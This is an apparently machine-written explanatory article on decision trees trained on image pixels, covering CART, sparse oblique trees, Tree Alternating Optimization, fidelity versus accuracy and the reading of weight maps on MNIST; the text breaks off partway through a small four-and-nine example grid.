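# Explaining image classifiers with decision trees trained on pixels

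## What a tree over pixels is meant to explain

A decision tree trained on pixels is a set of if-then rules that sorts images into classes by testing how bright they are at particular places. Such trees belong to interpretable machine learning, which builds predictive models people can read or tries to make unreadable ones readable. The tests show which parts of an image separate a 4 from a 9, or a coat from a shirt, across a whole collection of images. *Interpretable Image Classification Using Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2022) sets out the approach most directly. What such a tree can explain depends on what its makers fitted it to.

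### Images as lists of numbers

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using images that people have already labelled. Reading the numbers afterwards gives almost no idea why a particular image got its class.

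A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each number is the brightness at one position. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024), a machine-learning paper that uses small greyscale test images, gives the usual scale, on which 0 is black and 255 is white. An image of 28 by 28 positions has 784 numbers, which programmers commonly store as one flat list. A pixel feature is one entry in that list, the brightness at one fixed position. If rows, columns and entries are counted from zero, the pixel in row 14 and column 14, near the middle, is entry 14 × 28 + 14 = 406 in every such image. Colour images have three values per position, so one of 64 by 64 positions has 12,288 pixel features.

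The flat list doesn't record which pixels are neighbours. Entry 434 lies directly below entry 406 in the picture, for example, but an ordinary decision tree makes no use of this. If the 784 positions were shuffled in the same way for every image, a tree trained on the result would do as well as before, though no person could recognise a digit. To see the shapes, a person has to put the numbers back into their original grid.

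Two datasets recur in this work. MNIST, which dates from 1998 and became a standard test for classifiers, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement with the same number of images in the same format. Its images are product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, in ten classes including T-shirts and ankle boots.

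A pixel feature only means much if the same position shows roughly the same part of the object in each image, so how the images were made matters more than usual here. Xiao and colleagues took the front view of each product, trimmed the empty border, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, centred the result and inverted the brightness, so the clothing mostly appears light on black. Photographs of streets or animals are not aligned in this way.

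### Trees, leaves and rules

A decision tree classifies an input with a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The input starts at the root, and each test sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, an end point labeled with a class.

The root of a toy tree for the digits 0, 1 and 8 tests whether pixel 406 is brighter than 128. A typical 0 has its hole there, so a "no" leads to a leaf for 0. A "yes" leads to a test on pixel 542, in row 19 and column 10, where an upright 8 has the left side of its lower loop and an upright 1 has no stroke. If that pixel is bright, the image ends in a leaf for 8, and otherwise in a leaf for 1.

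A rule is the conjunction of all the tests on the way from the root to one leaf, with the leaf's class as the conclusion. Here one rule runs: if pixel 406 is above 128 and pixel 542 is above 128, the class is 8. The tree has three leaves and so three rules. Every image ends in exactly one leaf, which means that the rules never overlap and leave no image out. (They can still be wrong. A slanted 1 could easily miss the middle pixel and end up as a 0.)

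In practice, a learning algorithm derives a tree's tests from labelled examples, and a test may combine several features. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe a tree that uses the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater to decide whether a cup of water is liquid. It classifies the water as liquid if the two add up to between 0 and 100 degrees. Water in a room at −10 degrees with a heater that adds 20 is therefore liquid, but neither number is enough to decide this alone. Tests on weighted sums of pixels work the same way.

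A leaf usually contains examples of more than one class, so State and colleagues attach to each leaf an estimated probability for every class. The leaf predicts the most probable class, and that probability is the rule's confidence. They also report a rule's coverage, the estimated share of inputs that satisfy all its tests. In one demonstration on artificial data, a rule has a confidence of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.2493, so it has no known exceptions and applies to about a quarter of the cases.

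### Global and local, accuracy and fidelity

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels of a single image that contributed most to the predicted class, and LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. A global explanation is meant to hold for all inputs. A tree provides both, at least for its own predictions, because its complete set of rules covers every input and the one rule that a given image satisfies explains that image's prediction.

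One reason to want a global explanation is the complaint in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) that an image's saliency map can look much the same whichever class it is computed for. A simpler reason is that, even with local explanations of a thousand 4s, somebody still has to work out what the 4s have in common. A tree shows this directly, provided it stays small. Hada and colleagues concede that a tree with thousands of single-feature tests is very hard to interpret, and State and colleagues have the same reservation about size.

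Two numbers measure how good a tree is, and they answer to different things. Write $x_n$ for the n-th of $N$ images, $y_n$ for its true label, $T(x_n)$ for the tree's prediction and $h(x_n)$ for the prediction of some other classifier. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[T(x_n) = y_n] \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[T(x_n) = h(x_n)]$$

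where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the share of images on which the tree agrees with the labels. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the classifier it is meant to explain. This is the simplest version; *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several other measures of agreement that researchers use for the same purpose.

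A tree's accuracy and its agreement with the classifier don't determine each other. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly and a tree agrees with it on 95. If the five images they disagree on are the classifier's five mistakes, and the tree labels them correctly, the tree gets all 100 right. If the classifier was right on those five images, the tree gets 90 right.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a real case of this gap in a table of medical insurance costs. Costs are quantities, not classes, so the measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A neural network scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78. A linear model fitted to the network's outputs scored 0.92 against those outputs but only 0.67 on the true costs. The two linear models have the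 same form and inputs, and differ only in their training target.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it as agreement "under a specified evaluation distribution". In Eshbaugh's results on California house prices, a linear stand-in for a network had a fidelity of about 0.65 across the middle range of incomes, where both were trained, but 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth of homes.

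### Three uses of a tree

People train trees on labelled data for different reasons, and discussions of interpretability often run the reasons together.

The tree may be the classifier itself. The best ordinary decision tree that Xiao and colleagues tried got about 89% of the MNIST test images right and about 80% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Support vector machines, which are much harder to read, reached about 98% and 90%. The tree is less accurate, but its user needs no separate explanation, because the rule that an image satisfies is the reason it got its class. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, classify this as transparency, which they distinguish from explanations constructed afterwards for a model nobody can read.

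A tree can also be used to study a dataset. It is trained as before, with the images as input and the labels as target, but the researcher wants to know which pixels go with which label in this collection and doesn't intend to use the tree to classify new images. Accuracy on unseen images still matters, as evidence that the tree's tests reflect more than accidents of the training set. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations come about, likewise distinguishes interpreting data from interpreting a model or its outputs. Zhong adds that what a procedure extracts is only candidate evidence, and that whether anyone finds meaning in it is a separate question.

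A tree can also stand in for another classifier. The tree is then usually called a surrogate, and Vidal and Ferry, in their survey, call the other classifier the "teacher". One runs the teacher on a set of inputs and trains the tree on its outputs instead of the true labels. In the formulas above, $h(x_n)$ replaces $y_n$ as the target. Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks this way in the 1990s, though Hada and colleagues point out that the early successes involved single-layer networks on very small problems, where a tree trained directly on the labels was nearly as accurate as the network.

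A label-trained tree is one fitted to the dataset's own labels, whatever the purpose. A prediction-trained tree is one fitted to another classifier's outputs.

| Use of the tree | Target in training | What the rules can be about |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | True labels | The tree's own decisions, exactly |
| Study of a dataset | True labels | Which pixels go with which label in that dataset |
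| Surrogate | Another classifier's outputs | That classifier's decisions, as far as fidelity allows |

Readers cannot tell from a finished tree which row it belongs to, because trees in all three rows have pixel tests at the nodes and class names at the leaves. Whoever publishes a tree therefore has to report where the target came from.

Users of REASONX, a program by State and colleagues that answers queries about decision trees, supply part of that information when they load a tree at the start of a session. The call `r.model(clf1)` loads the tree `clf1` as the model under study, while `r.model(clf1, bb=clf2)` loads it as a surrogate for the black box `clf2`, a classifier that can't be read directly. The rules look alike in both cases, but a rule's confidence has a different meaning. It is the estimated probability that the rule's conclusion matches the true label if the tree is itself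 the model, or the output of `clf2` if the tree is a surrogate.

State and colleagues compare the two cases on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A label-trained tree with three levels of tests had an accuracy of 0.802, and XGBoost, a more complex classifier, had 0.851. A surrogate tree, also with three levels, agreed with XGBoost on 92.1% of the records held out from training. REASONX works on tables like this, not on images. It also has no separate setting for a tree trained to study a dataset. A user would enter such a tree with the shorter call, since there is no second classifier to name.

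### From neurons to pixels

The approach began with the study of neurons, the units inside a network that each compute one number from the numbers before them. Suryabhan Singh Hada completed his dissertation, *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*, at the University of California, Merced, in 2022 under Carreira-Perpiñán's supervision. Part of it characterises the inputs that excite a given neuron to a given level. Another part uses decision trees to find which groups of neurons are responsible for which class.

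Hada and colleagues published the method in 2021. They cut a trained network in two. The front part, $F$, turns an image $x$ into a list of neuron outputs $F(x)$, and the back part, $g$, turns that list into a class, so the whole network is $g(F(x))$. They then trained a tree to replace $g$, with the neuron outputs as its features. In one experiment they used a VGG16 network tuned to classify photographs into 16 classes, including goldfish and warplanes. The tree they chose used 1,366 of the 8,192 neurons at the cut and had a test error of 7.90%, compared with 6.79% for the network. A smaller tree, with exactly one leaf per class, used 408 neurons and had an error of 9.56%.

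These trees were trained on the true labels, even though their purpose was to explain a network. Hada and colleagues justify this in a footnote, saying that their networks made almost no errors on the training images, so the true labels and the network's predictions were nearly identical. For VGG16, the training error was 0.2%, or about 32 of 16,000 images.

If $F$ passes the image on unchanged, the tree's features are the pixels themselves. The 2021 paper mentions this special case before moving on to the neurons. In the dissertation, Hada applies the method "directly over the input features". The abstract presents this as a way to interpret large datasets by finding the features associated with a class, those that tell several classes apart, and even those that distinguish sub-groups within one class. Applied this way, the method involves no network unless a network supplies the labels.

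In the abstract of their 2022 paper on images, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán give their aim as interpreting image datasets, although the title refers to image classification and might suggest a new classifier or an explanation of an existing one. The title of a companion paper on text from the same year more directly describes the trees as "a tool to interpret natural language processing datasets".

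## How a tree learns which pixels to test

A person could pick the two tests in the toy tree for the digits 0, 1 and 8 after looking at a few digits. For a tree that has to sort 60,000 training images into ten classes, an algorithm picks the tests. The standard algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors described in a 1984 book. CART normally uses axis-aligned splits, which are tests that compare a single pixel with a threshold. CART makes poor trees for images, and Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's method uses an algorithm with a different kind of test and a different way of choosing it.

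### Choosing one pixel at a time

CART builds a tree from the root down. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, 1994) describes the general procedure. If all the examples at a node belong to one class, the algorithm stops splitting that node. Otherwise, it scores every available test by how well the test separates the classes, splits the examples with the best one, and repeats the process on each part.

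The score is usually the Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of the examples at a node belongs to class $k$, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

A node's Gini impurity is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the node, with the first one put back before the second draw, have different labels. It is 0 if the node contains only one class.

Suppose 100 fours and 100 nines reach a node, so that $G = 1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.50$. Now take a pixel near the top of the image, where the loop of a 9 closes and most people leave a 4 open. Say it is dark in 90 of the fours and 20 of the nines, which go left, and bright in the other 10 fours and 80 nines, which go right. The left side has an impurity of $1 - (90/110)^2 - (20/110)^2 \approx 0.298$ and the right side one of $1 - (10/90)^2 - (80/90)^2 \approx 0.198$. CART weights each side by its share of the images:

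$$\frac{110}{200} \times 0.298 + \frac{90}{200} \times 0.198 \approx 0.25$$

One test on one pixel has halved the impurity. CART computes the impurity that would remain after a test on every pixel at every threshold, and keeps the test that leaves the least.

The Gini impurity can distinguish between splits that make the same number of mistakes. If each side predicts its more common digit, the split above gets 30 images wrong. Another pixel might send 70 fours and no nines to the left, and 30 fours and all 100 nines to the right. That split also gets 30 wrong, but it looks better because its left side contains only fours and needs no more splitting. The Gini impurity reflects this (0.23 against 0.25). The general reason, given in Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (2018), is that the Gini impurity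 is more sensitive to changes in the class proportions.

The search takes little computation. A pixel has 256 possible brightness values and so at most 255 useful thresholds. Each node of an MNIST tree therefore has fewer than 200,000 candidate tests, few enough for CART to try them all. CART grows the tree until it is too large, then prunes it by removing nodes that contribute little to accuracy.

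CART's weakness is that it picks the best test for each node without considering the tests below it, and never revises that choice. Suppose class A contains the images in which two particular pixels match (both bright or both dark) and class B those in which they differ, with all four combinations equally common. Testing either pixel alone leaves the classes evenly mixed in both branches, so CART measures no improvement from either test, although two levels of tests would sort the images perfectly.

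People have accepted this greedy procedure because finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. According to van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), this is why most early algorithms made locally good choices instead. Some solvers do search for the best tree, but in *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019), Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues put their practical limit at a depth of about 4, where depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf.

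### Why single pixels suit images badly

A pen stroke in MNIST is a few pixels wide, so a pixel and its neighbour are usually bright or dark together. Once a tree has tested one of them, testing the other adds little information. Several pixels near the best one also score almost as well, and a handful of training images can determine which one the tree tests, so the pixel's exact position matters little when interpreting the tree.

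Strokes also vary between writers. Some people draw the bar that closes the top of a 9 in row 5 of the image and others in row 9, so a test on a single pixel misses most of these bars. To detect the bar in any of five rows, a tree has to test five pixels in a chain, and each test splits off part of the data, leaving fewer images for choosing later tests. Murthy and colleagues describe the geometric version of this problem, in which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary between two classes with a staircase.

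The resulting tree is large. Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained two common implementations of CART on the MNIST pixels, and both classified about 88% of the test images correctly. The trees had depths of 18 to 19 and between 805 and 900 leaves on average. With 60,000 training images, that is about 70 images per leaf, and the rule for a leaf can have up to 19 conditions. A person could not learn what distinguishes a 4 from a 9 by reading 900 such rules.

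The same experiments suggest that greedy training is only a small part of the problem. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also improved finished CART trees with a non-greedy algorithm, still using single-pixel tests. Test accuracy rose from 88.05% to 88.52%, and the trees stayed the same size. This doesn't show how good the best possible single-pixel tree would be, since the algorithm kept the layout that CART had given each tree. But the same algorithm improved accuracy much more when it used a different kind of test.

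Hada and colleagues call axis-aligned trees "wholly inadequate" for pixels. One such tree classifies 88% of digits correctly, but digits are an easy case. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) tested CART on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and it classified 30.46% correctly.

### Weighted sums of pixels

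An oblique split tests several pixels together. Let $x$ be the list of 784 brightness values, $w$ a list of 784 weights and $b$ a single number, the bias. The test is whether

$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_{j=1}^{784} w_j x_j + b \;\geq\; 0$$

An image that passes the test goes to one child, and any other image goes to the other. Ink on a pixel with a positive weight counts towards passing, ink on a pixel with a negative weight counts against it, and a pixel with a weight of zero has no effect. If all the weights but one are zero, the test is an axis-aligned split, so an oblique tree can make any split that a single-pixel tree can.

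A single test can now detect the bar at the top of a 9, even though its row varies between images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the five pixels in rows 5 to 9 each have a weight of 1, and $b = -0.5$, then a bright stroke through any of those rows brings the sum above zero. This test replaces a chain of five and sends the images down the same branch.

One reason oblique splits remained rare for decades after Breiman and his co-authors proposed them in 1984 is that people can't read them. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) argues that this is true for most datasets, because each test involves too many features for a user to reason about. Murthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that an oblique tree may have fewer leaves than an axis-aligned one but contain more information overall, because each test is more complicated. For example, a tree with 40 tests, each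 with 784 weights, contains more than 30,000 numbers.

The other objection is that good oblique splits are hard to find. Murthy and colleagues count at most $n \cdot d$ axis-aligned splits of $n$ examples with $d$ features, but up to $2^d \binom{n}{d}$ oblique ones. With 60,000 images and 784 pixels, the second figure has about 2,000 digits. An algorithm also can't move smoothly towards the best weights, because the impurity stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps when an image crosses to the other side of the split. The early methods adjusted one weight at a time and often got stuck. Murthy and colleagues' own program, OC1, added random jumps to escape. It still reached only 74.34% accuracy on MNIST in the Zharmagambetov comparison, well below ordinary CART, which tests single pixels.

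Sparsity is an answer to the first objection. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that oblique rules are harder to interpret especially when the weights are not sparse, that is, when a test draws on many features at once. A sparse oblique tree is one in which most weights are exactly zero. The usual way to get one is to charge for weights during training, by adding a penalty to whatever the algorithm is minimizing:

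$$\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 = \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{784} |w_j|$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the price. Statisticians know the same device from the lasso, a form of linear regression that uses few variables.

The absolute value makes some weights exactly zero because moving a weight away from zero raises the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit, however small the move. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a pixel would reduce the training loss by only 0.3 per unit of weight, its weight stays at zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights would be close to zero for a tiny weight, so nearly every pixel would keep a nonzero weight.

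Because of the penalty, a pixel with zero weight in the tree may be just as informative as the weighted pixel beside it. If two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every image, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 give identical sums and incur the same penalty, so training favours none of these choices. Real neighbours are merely similar, and small differences in the data determine how the weight is divided between them.

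Sparse oblique splits are also used in trees that nobody intends to read. Lubonja, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* that these splits are part of the top-ranked configuration of Google's Yggdrasil Decision Forests, a program for training large collections of trees whose predictions are combined.

### Improving a whole tree at once

Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO; Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018) deals with the second objection. CART builds a tree from scratch, but TAO starts with a complete tree and improves it by re-optimizing one group of nodes at a time while the rest stay fixed. The starting tree can come from CART, or it can have random weights in every node, which worked about as well in later experiments.

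TAO has one objective for the whole tree. If $\Theta$ stands for all the weights, biases and leaf labels together, it looks for the $\Theta$ that minimizes

$$E(\Theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[T(x_n; \Theta) \neq y_n] \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{nodes } i} \lVert w_i \rVert_1$$

The first part counts the training images the tree gets wrong, and the second is a penalty on all the weights. CART grows a tree by lowering the impurity of one node at a time, without computing anything like the first part. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali point out that impurity is only indirectly related to how many images the finished tree classifies correctly.

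Minimizing $E$ over everything at once is hopeless, but two facts about trees break it into manageable pieces.

The first concerns nodes that don't lie above or below each other, such as the two children of the root. Every image follows a single path, so no image reaches both nodes, and the test at one cannot affect the images at the other. With the rest of the tree fixed, the total error is the sum of a part that depends on one node, a part that depends on the other, and a constant. The penalty is already a sum over nodes, so TAO can optimize the two separately. The same is true for all the nodes at any one depth, which a computer can process in parallel. It isn't true for a node and its descendant, because changing the upper test changes which images reach the lower one.

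The second fact is that if everything below a node is fixed, the node's test matters only for images that get the right digit down one branch and a wrong digit down the other. Suppose 1,000 training images reach the node, and we send each one down both branches. If 700 get the right digit either way and 100 get a wrong digit either way, the test makes no difference to these 800. Of the other 200, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call "care" points, 150 get the right digit only if they go left and 50 only if they go right.

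So the node has a two-class problem with 200 examples, and the classes are "left" and "right". The original digit labels are no longer used, and a 3 and a 7 may both be labeled "left" if the left branch classifies both correctly. The number of mistakes on these 200 examples, plus a constant, equals the number of mistakes the whole tree makes. Because each example is labeled with its correct branch, ordinary methods for two-class problems apply. This is the main advantage over older methods for oblique trees, which had no such labels and had to search for weights that lower an impurity.

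For single-pixel tests, TAO solves the node's problem exactly by trying every pixel and threshold, as CART does. It can't do this for oblique tests, because finding the weighted sum that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Instead, TAO replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother measure that also depends on how far each image is from the correct side. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali used a linear support vector machine for this, and Hada and colleagues used logistic regression, both with the penalty on absolute weights. Standard software solves either problem quickly.

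Each leaf takes the most common label among the training images that reach it, since no other single label would match more of them.

Each pass of TAO starts with the deepest nodes and works up to the root, one level at a time. The next pass starts at the bottom again, because changes higher in the tree have sent some images down different branches. In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm usually stopped after about seven passes.

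### How nodes disappear

TAO never adds a node, but it often ends with far fewer than it started with. In the example above, a perfect test would leave the 100 images that are wrong either way. Sending all 1,000 images to the left would leave those and the 50 that needed to go right, so 150 mistakes. The pixels at this node can save at most 50 mistakes. If the weights needed to do that cost more than 50 under the penalty, the cheapest choice is to set all of them to zero. (In practice the smoother measure replaces the count, so the trade isn't literally in mistakes, but it works the same way.)

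If all of a node's weights are zero, its test reduces to $b \geq 0$, which has the same result for every image, so every image goes down the same branch. TAO replaces the node with that branch. It also replaces a branch with a single leaf if all the training images in it have the same label. TAO makes these changes only in the last pass, because a branch that is empty in one pass may receive images in a later one.

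The penalty thus reduces both the number of pixels in each test and the number of tests, so TAO can start from a tree that is much too large and shrink it to a suitable size during training.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, observe that the penalty leaves many more non-zero weights at nodes near the root than at nodes near the leaves. A pixel that helps with 1% of the images at a node helps with 600 images at the root of an MNIST tree, but with only 5 at a node that 500 images reach, and the penalty on a weight is the same at both. To correct this, they multiply the penalty at each node by $|R_i|^{\alpha}$, where $|R_i|$ is the number of training images that reach the node and $\alpha$ is a second adjustable number. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original penalty, and setting $\alpha =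 1$ makes the penalty proportional to the number of images.

### What TAO guarantees

If TAO solves each node's problem exactly, no step can increase the objective. For oblique trees the steps are approximate, and a solution that scores better on the smoother measure could in principle make more mistakes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán restore the guarantee by accepting new weights at a node only if they improve on the old ones there, but add that this check is often unnecessary in practice.

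The guarantee applies to the training images and doesn't directly cover new ones. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali state that TAO reaches a local optimum, where re-optimizing any one set of nodes while the rest stay fixed brings no further progress. A better tree that differs at several levels at once may still exist, and they have no bound on how much better it could be.

Two runs from different starting trees can therefore end in different trees, which is a problem if the tree is meant to describe the data. The 2018 paper offers some reassurance, because several of the same weight patterns tended to appear whatever the starting tree and its depth, once the penalty was high enough. However, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali observed this in a few nodes of MNIST trees and did not quantify it.

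### Pixel trees on MNIST

For their main experiment, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali split the 60,000 MNIST training images into 48,000 for training and 12,000 for choosing settings, and measured the final error on the 10,000 test images. They grew an oblique tree with CART, ran TAO on it with a weak penalty, and then raised the penalty step by step, starting each time from the previous tree. The table gives four trees from this sequence. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has splits, so a tree with 37 splits has 38 leaves and 75 nodes.

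| Tree | Splits | All nodes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART, oblique (starting tree) | 410 | 821 | 1.95% | 11.03% |
| TAO, weak penalty | 230 | 461 | 0.09% | about 5.7% |
| TAO, penalty with the best validation error (depth 8) | 37 | 75 | 4.27% | 5.69% |
| TAO, strong penalty (depth 7) | 16 | 33 | 10.61% | 10.19% |

TAO immediately halved the CART tree's test error and removed almost half of its splits. The CART tree had overfitted badly, and its test error was more than five times its training error. The test error may be unfair to CART, because this tree used oblique splits, which CART handles poorly. But the single-pixel CART trees of Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a test error of about 12%, so they would not have done better.

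TAO doesn't need to start from a CART tree. In the later experiments, oblique TAO trees with random starting weights reached an average test accuracy of 94.74% at a depth of 8, with about 178 leaves.

The tree with 33 nodes is the most surprising. It has 16 tests and makes fewer mistakes on new images than the CART tree with 410 tests. It has 17 leaves for ten digits, and the digits 4, 7, 8 and 9 have one leaf each. An image reaches the leaf for 7 after two tests, and the leaf for 4 or 9 after three. A person can read through the whole tree in a few minutes.

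Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali compare the tree's error of 5.69% with published results for other methods. Simple linear classifiers, which use one weighted sum per digit, have an error of about 12%. A small neural network does about as well as the tree, and so does a method that looks up the three most similar training images. The look-up method compares each new image with all 60,000 training images, while the tree compares it with at most about six lists of weights. An error of 5.69% was remarkable for a single decision tree in 2018, but the best classifiers are much more accurate. The tree makes more than forty times as many mistakes as a neural network cited by Bertsimas and colleagues, which has an accuracy of 99.87%.

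### Error against readability

The table shows that reducing the number of splits from 230 to 37 left the test error almost unchanged. Reducing it further to 16 raised the error by 4.5 percentage points, or 450 more test images with the wrong digit.

The tree with 230 splits got nearly every training image right, but many of its tests must have fitted peculiarities of those images, since removing them didn't make the tree less accurate on new ones. As the penalty increases, the training error rises steadily while the test error stays about level, until the two meet. Hada and colleagues report the same pattern for trees trained on the outputs of neurons. Once the two errors have met, increasing the penalty further removes tests and pixels that the tree needs to classify images correctly, and both errors rise together.

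No formula determines the right tree size. For classifying images, the sensible choice is the tree with the lowest validation error, which here has 75 nodes. Someone who wants to understand a dataset may prefer the 33-node tree, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali use to show how readable a tree can be. But it misclassifies one image in ten, so its rules describe typical digits and miss many unusual ones. A careful user would look at several trees in the sequence and check which tests appear in all of them. Computing the trees is quick, taking one to four minutes per penalty setting in the 2018 experiments.

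It also isn't obvious what "simple" should mean. Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2019), in *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees*, distinguish few features per test from few features in the whole tree. A single-pixel tree with 800 tests is as sparse as possible in the first respect and may still involve hundreds of different pixels. The penalty on absolute weights acts on each test separately and gives no discount for using the same pixel twice. Blanquero and colleagues add a second penalty, which for each feature charges only for its largest weight anywhere in the tree:

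$$\lambda^{G} \sum_{j} \max_{i} |w_{ij}|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ at node $i$. Once a feature has a large weight at one node, using it at another adds nothing to the penalty, so the tree tends to reuse the features it already has. In their experiments on tabular data, they could often improve both kinds of sparsity without losing accuracy. The second kind is perhaps less important for images, because a person sees the pixels of one test together, as a picture, and doesn't have to remember them individually.

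Researchers are still working on this trade-off. A TAO page hosted by UC Merced offers a Python implementation dated July 2026 and lists a 2026 paper by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada on pruning trees to make them more interpretable.

### The hyperplane trees of 2024

Since 2018, other researchers have trained trees on the same pixels with much lower error. The hyperplane trees of Bertsimas and colleagues also test weighted sums of pixels (a hyperplane is the boundary that such a test defines). Trees of depth 4 got an average of 97.64% of the MNIST test images right. The best tree, which was deeper, got 98.61% right, so its error was 1.39%, about a quarter of the TAO tree's 5.69%. CART got 86.00% right in the same comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, the best hyperplane tree got 90.55% right, compared with about 80% for ordinary decision trees.

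These trees are harder to read than the trees of depth 8, even though their depth is only 4. They are soft trees, in which an image goes down both branches at every node in different proportions, so no single rule accounts for its class. Each leaf is a linear classifier, with another weighted sum of all the pixels for every class, rather than a single label. Bertsimas and colleagues keep the weights small with a penalty on their squares, which, unlike the penalty on absolute values, doesn't set them to zero.

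Most of the tree's weights are in its leaves. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Each test has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and each leaf has 784 weights for each of the ten digits, so the tests contain 11,760 weights and the leaves 125,440. A large part of the classification therefore probably happens in the leaves, which the tree structure doesn't explain. Bertsimas and colleagues plot the weights of some MNIST nodes as images, and find that those near the root form no specific shapes, while deeper ones have more meaningful structure.

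In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, the best hyperplane tree, which tests weighted sums of pixels, classified 53.29% of images correctly. Replacing the weighted sums with small movable filters, which respond to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image, raised accuracy to 68.64%. But these filters aren't tied to fixed positions, so a reader can't tell which pixels a test depends on without looking at a particular image.

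## Pixel groups that separate classes

A weighted sum of fixed pixels uses the same places in every image, so a person can view the test as a picture. The picture shows the split's pixel group (the pixels with non-zero weight) and whether each pixel raises or lowers the sum. The group separates only the classes on the two sides of that split, and only for images that reach it.

### Drawing the weights

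To read a split of an MNIST tree, a person arranges its 784 weights in a 28 by 28 grid, in the same order as the pixels were listed. Colour shows the sign of each weight and shade shows its size, with zero weights left white. The person then lists the classes in the leaves below each branch. If images with a weighted sum of at least zero go right, pixels with positive weights favour the classes on the right, and pixels with negative weights favour those on the left.

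This works because each pixel has a position in the image. Hada and colleagues drew the weights on their 8,192 VGG16 neurons in the same way, as 91 by 91 squares, but the squares look random because the order of the neurons in the network is arbitrary.

Captions matter more than usual with these maps because the colours differ between papers. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali print positive weights in red and negative ones in blue, while Hada and colleagues, from the same laboratory, do the reverse. Hehn and Hamprecht (2017), in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees*, use grey, and stretch the weights of each map over the full range from black to white. If the weights at a node run from −0.2 to 0.6, a weight of zero appears as dark grey, a quarter of the way from black to white, and the map doesn't mark where the negative weights end. According to the TAO page at UC Merced, many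 figures in the 2024 journal version of the paper by Hada and colleagues have wrong labels, and the page recommends the preprint instead.

The strength of the colours can be compared only within one map. Doubling all of a split's weights and its bias doubles the sum for every image but doesn't change its sign, so every image still goes the same way. Darker colours therefore don't mean that a split is more important. Hada and colleagues rescale each node's weight vector to the same length before drawing it.

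A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Pixel $j$ adds $w_j x_j$ to the sum, and if the pixel is dark in nearly every image, it adds nothing to nearly every sum. To see what usually decides a split, one can compare the images that go right with those that go left. If $\bar{x}^{R}_j$ and $\bar{x}^{L}_j$ are the average brightness of pixel $j$ on the two sides, the gap between the average sums is

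$$\sum_j w_j \left(\bar{x}^{R}_j - \bar{x}^{L}_j\right)$$

and each term is the share of the gap that comes from one pixel. A map of these terms is often a better guide than a map of the bare weights.

### A four and a nine on a small grid

Here are a nine and a four on a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the weights of a split that separates them:

```
nine                     four                     weights
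0.0 0.9 1.0 0.8 0.0      1.0 0.0 0.1 0.0 1.0      0  1  1  1  0
1.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      1.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      0  0  0  0  0
0.9 1.0 1.0 1.0 0.9      0.9 1.0 1.0 1.0 0.9      0  0  0  0  0
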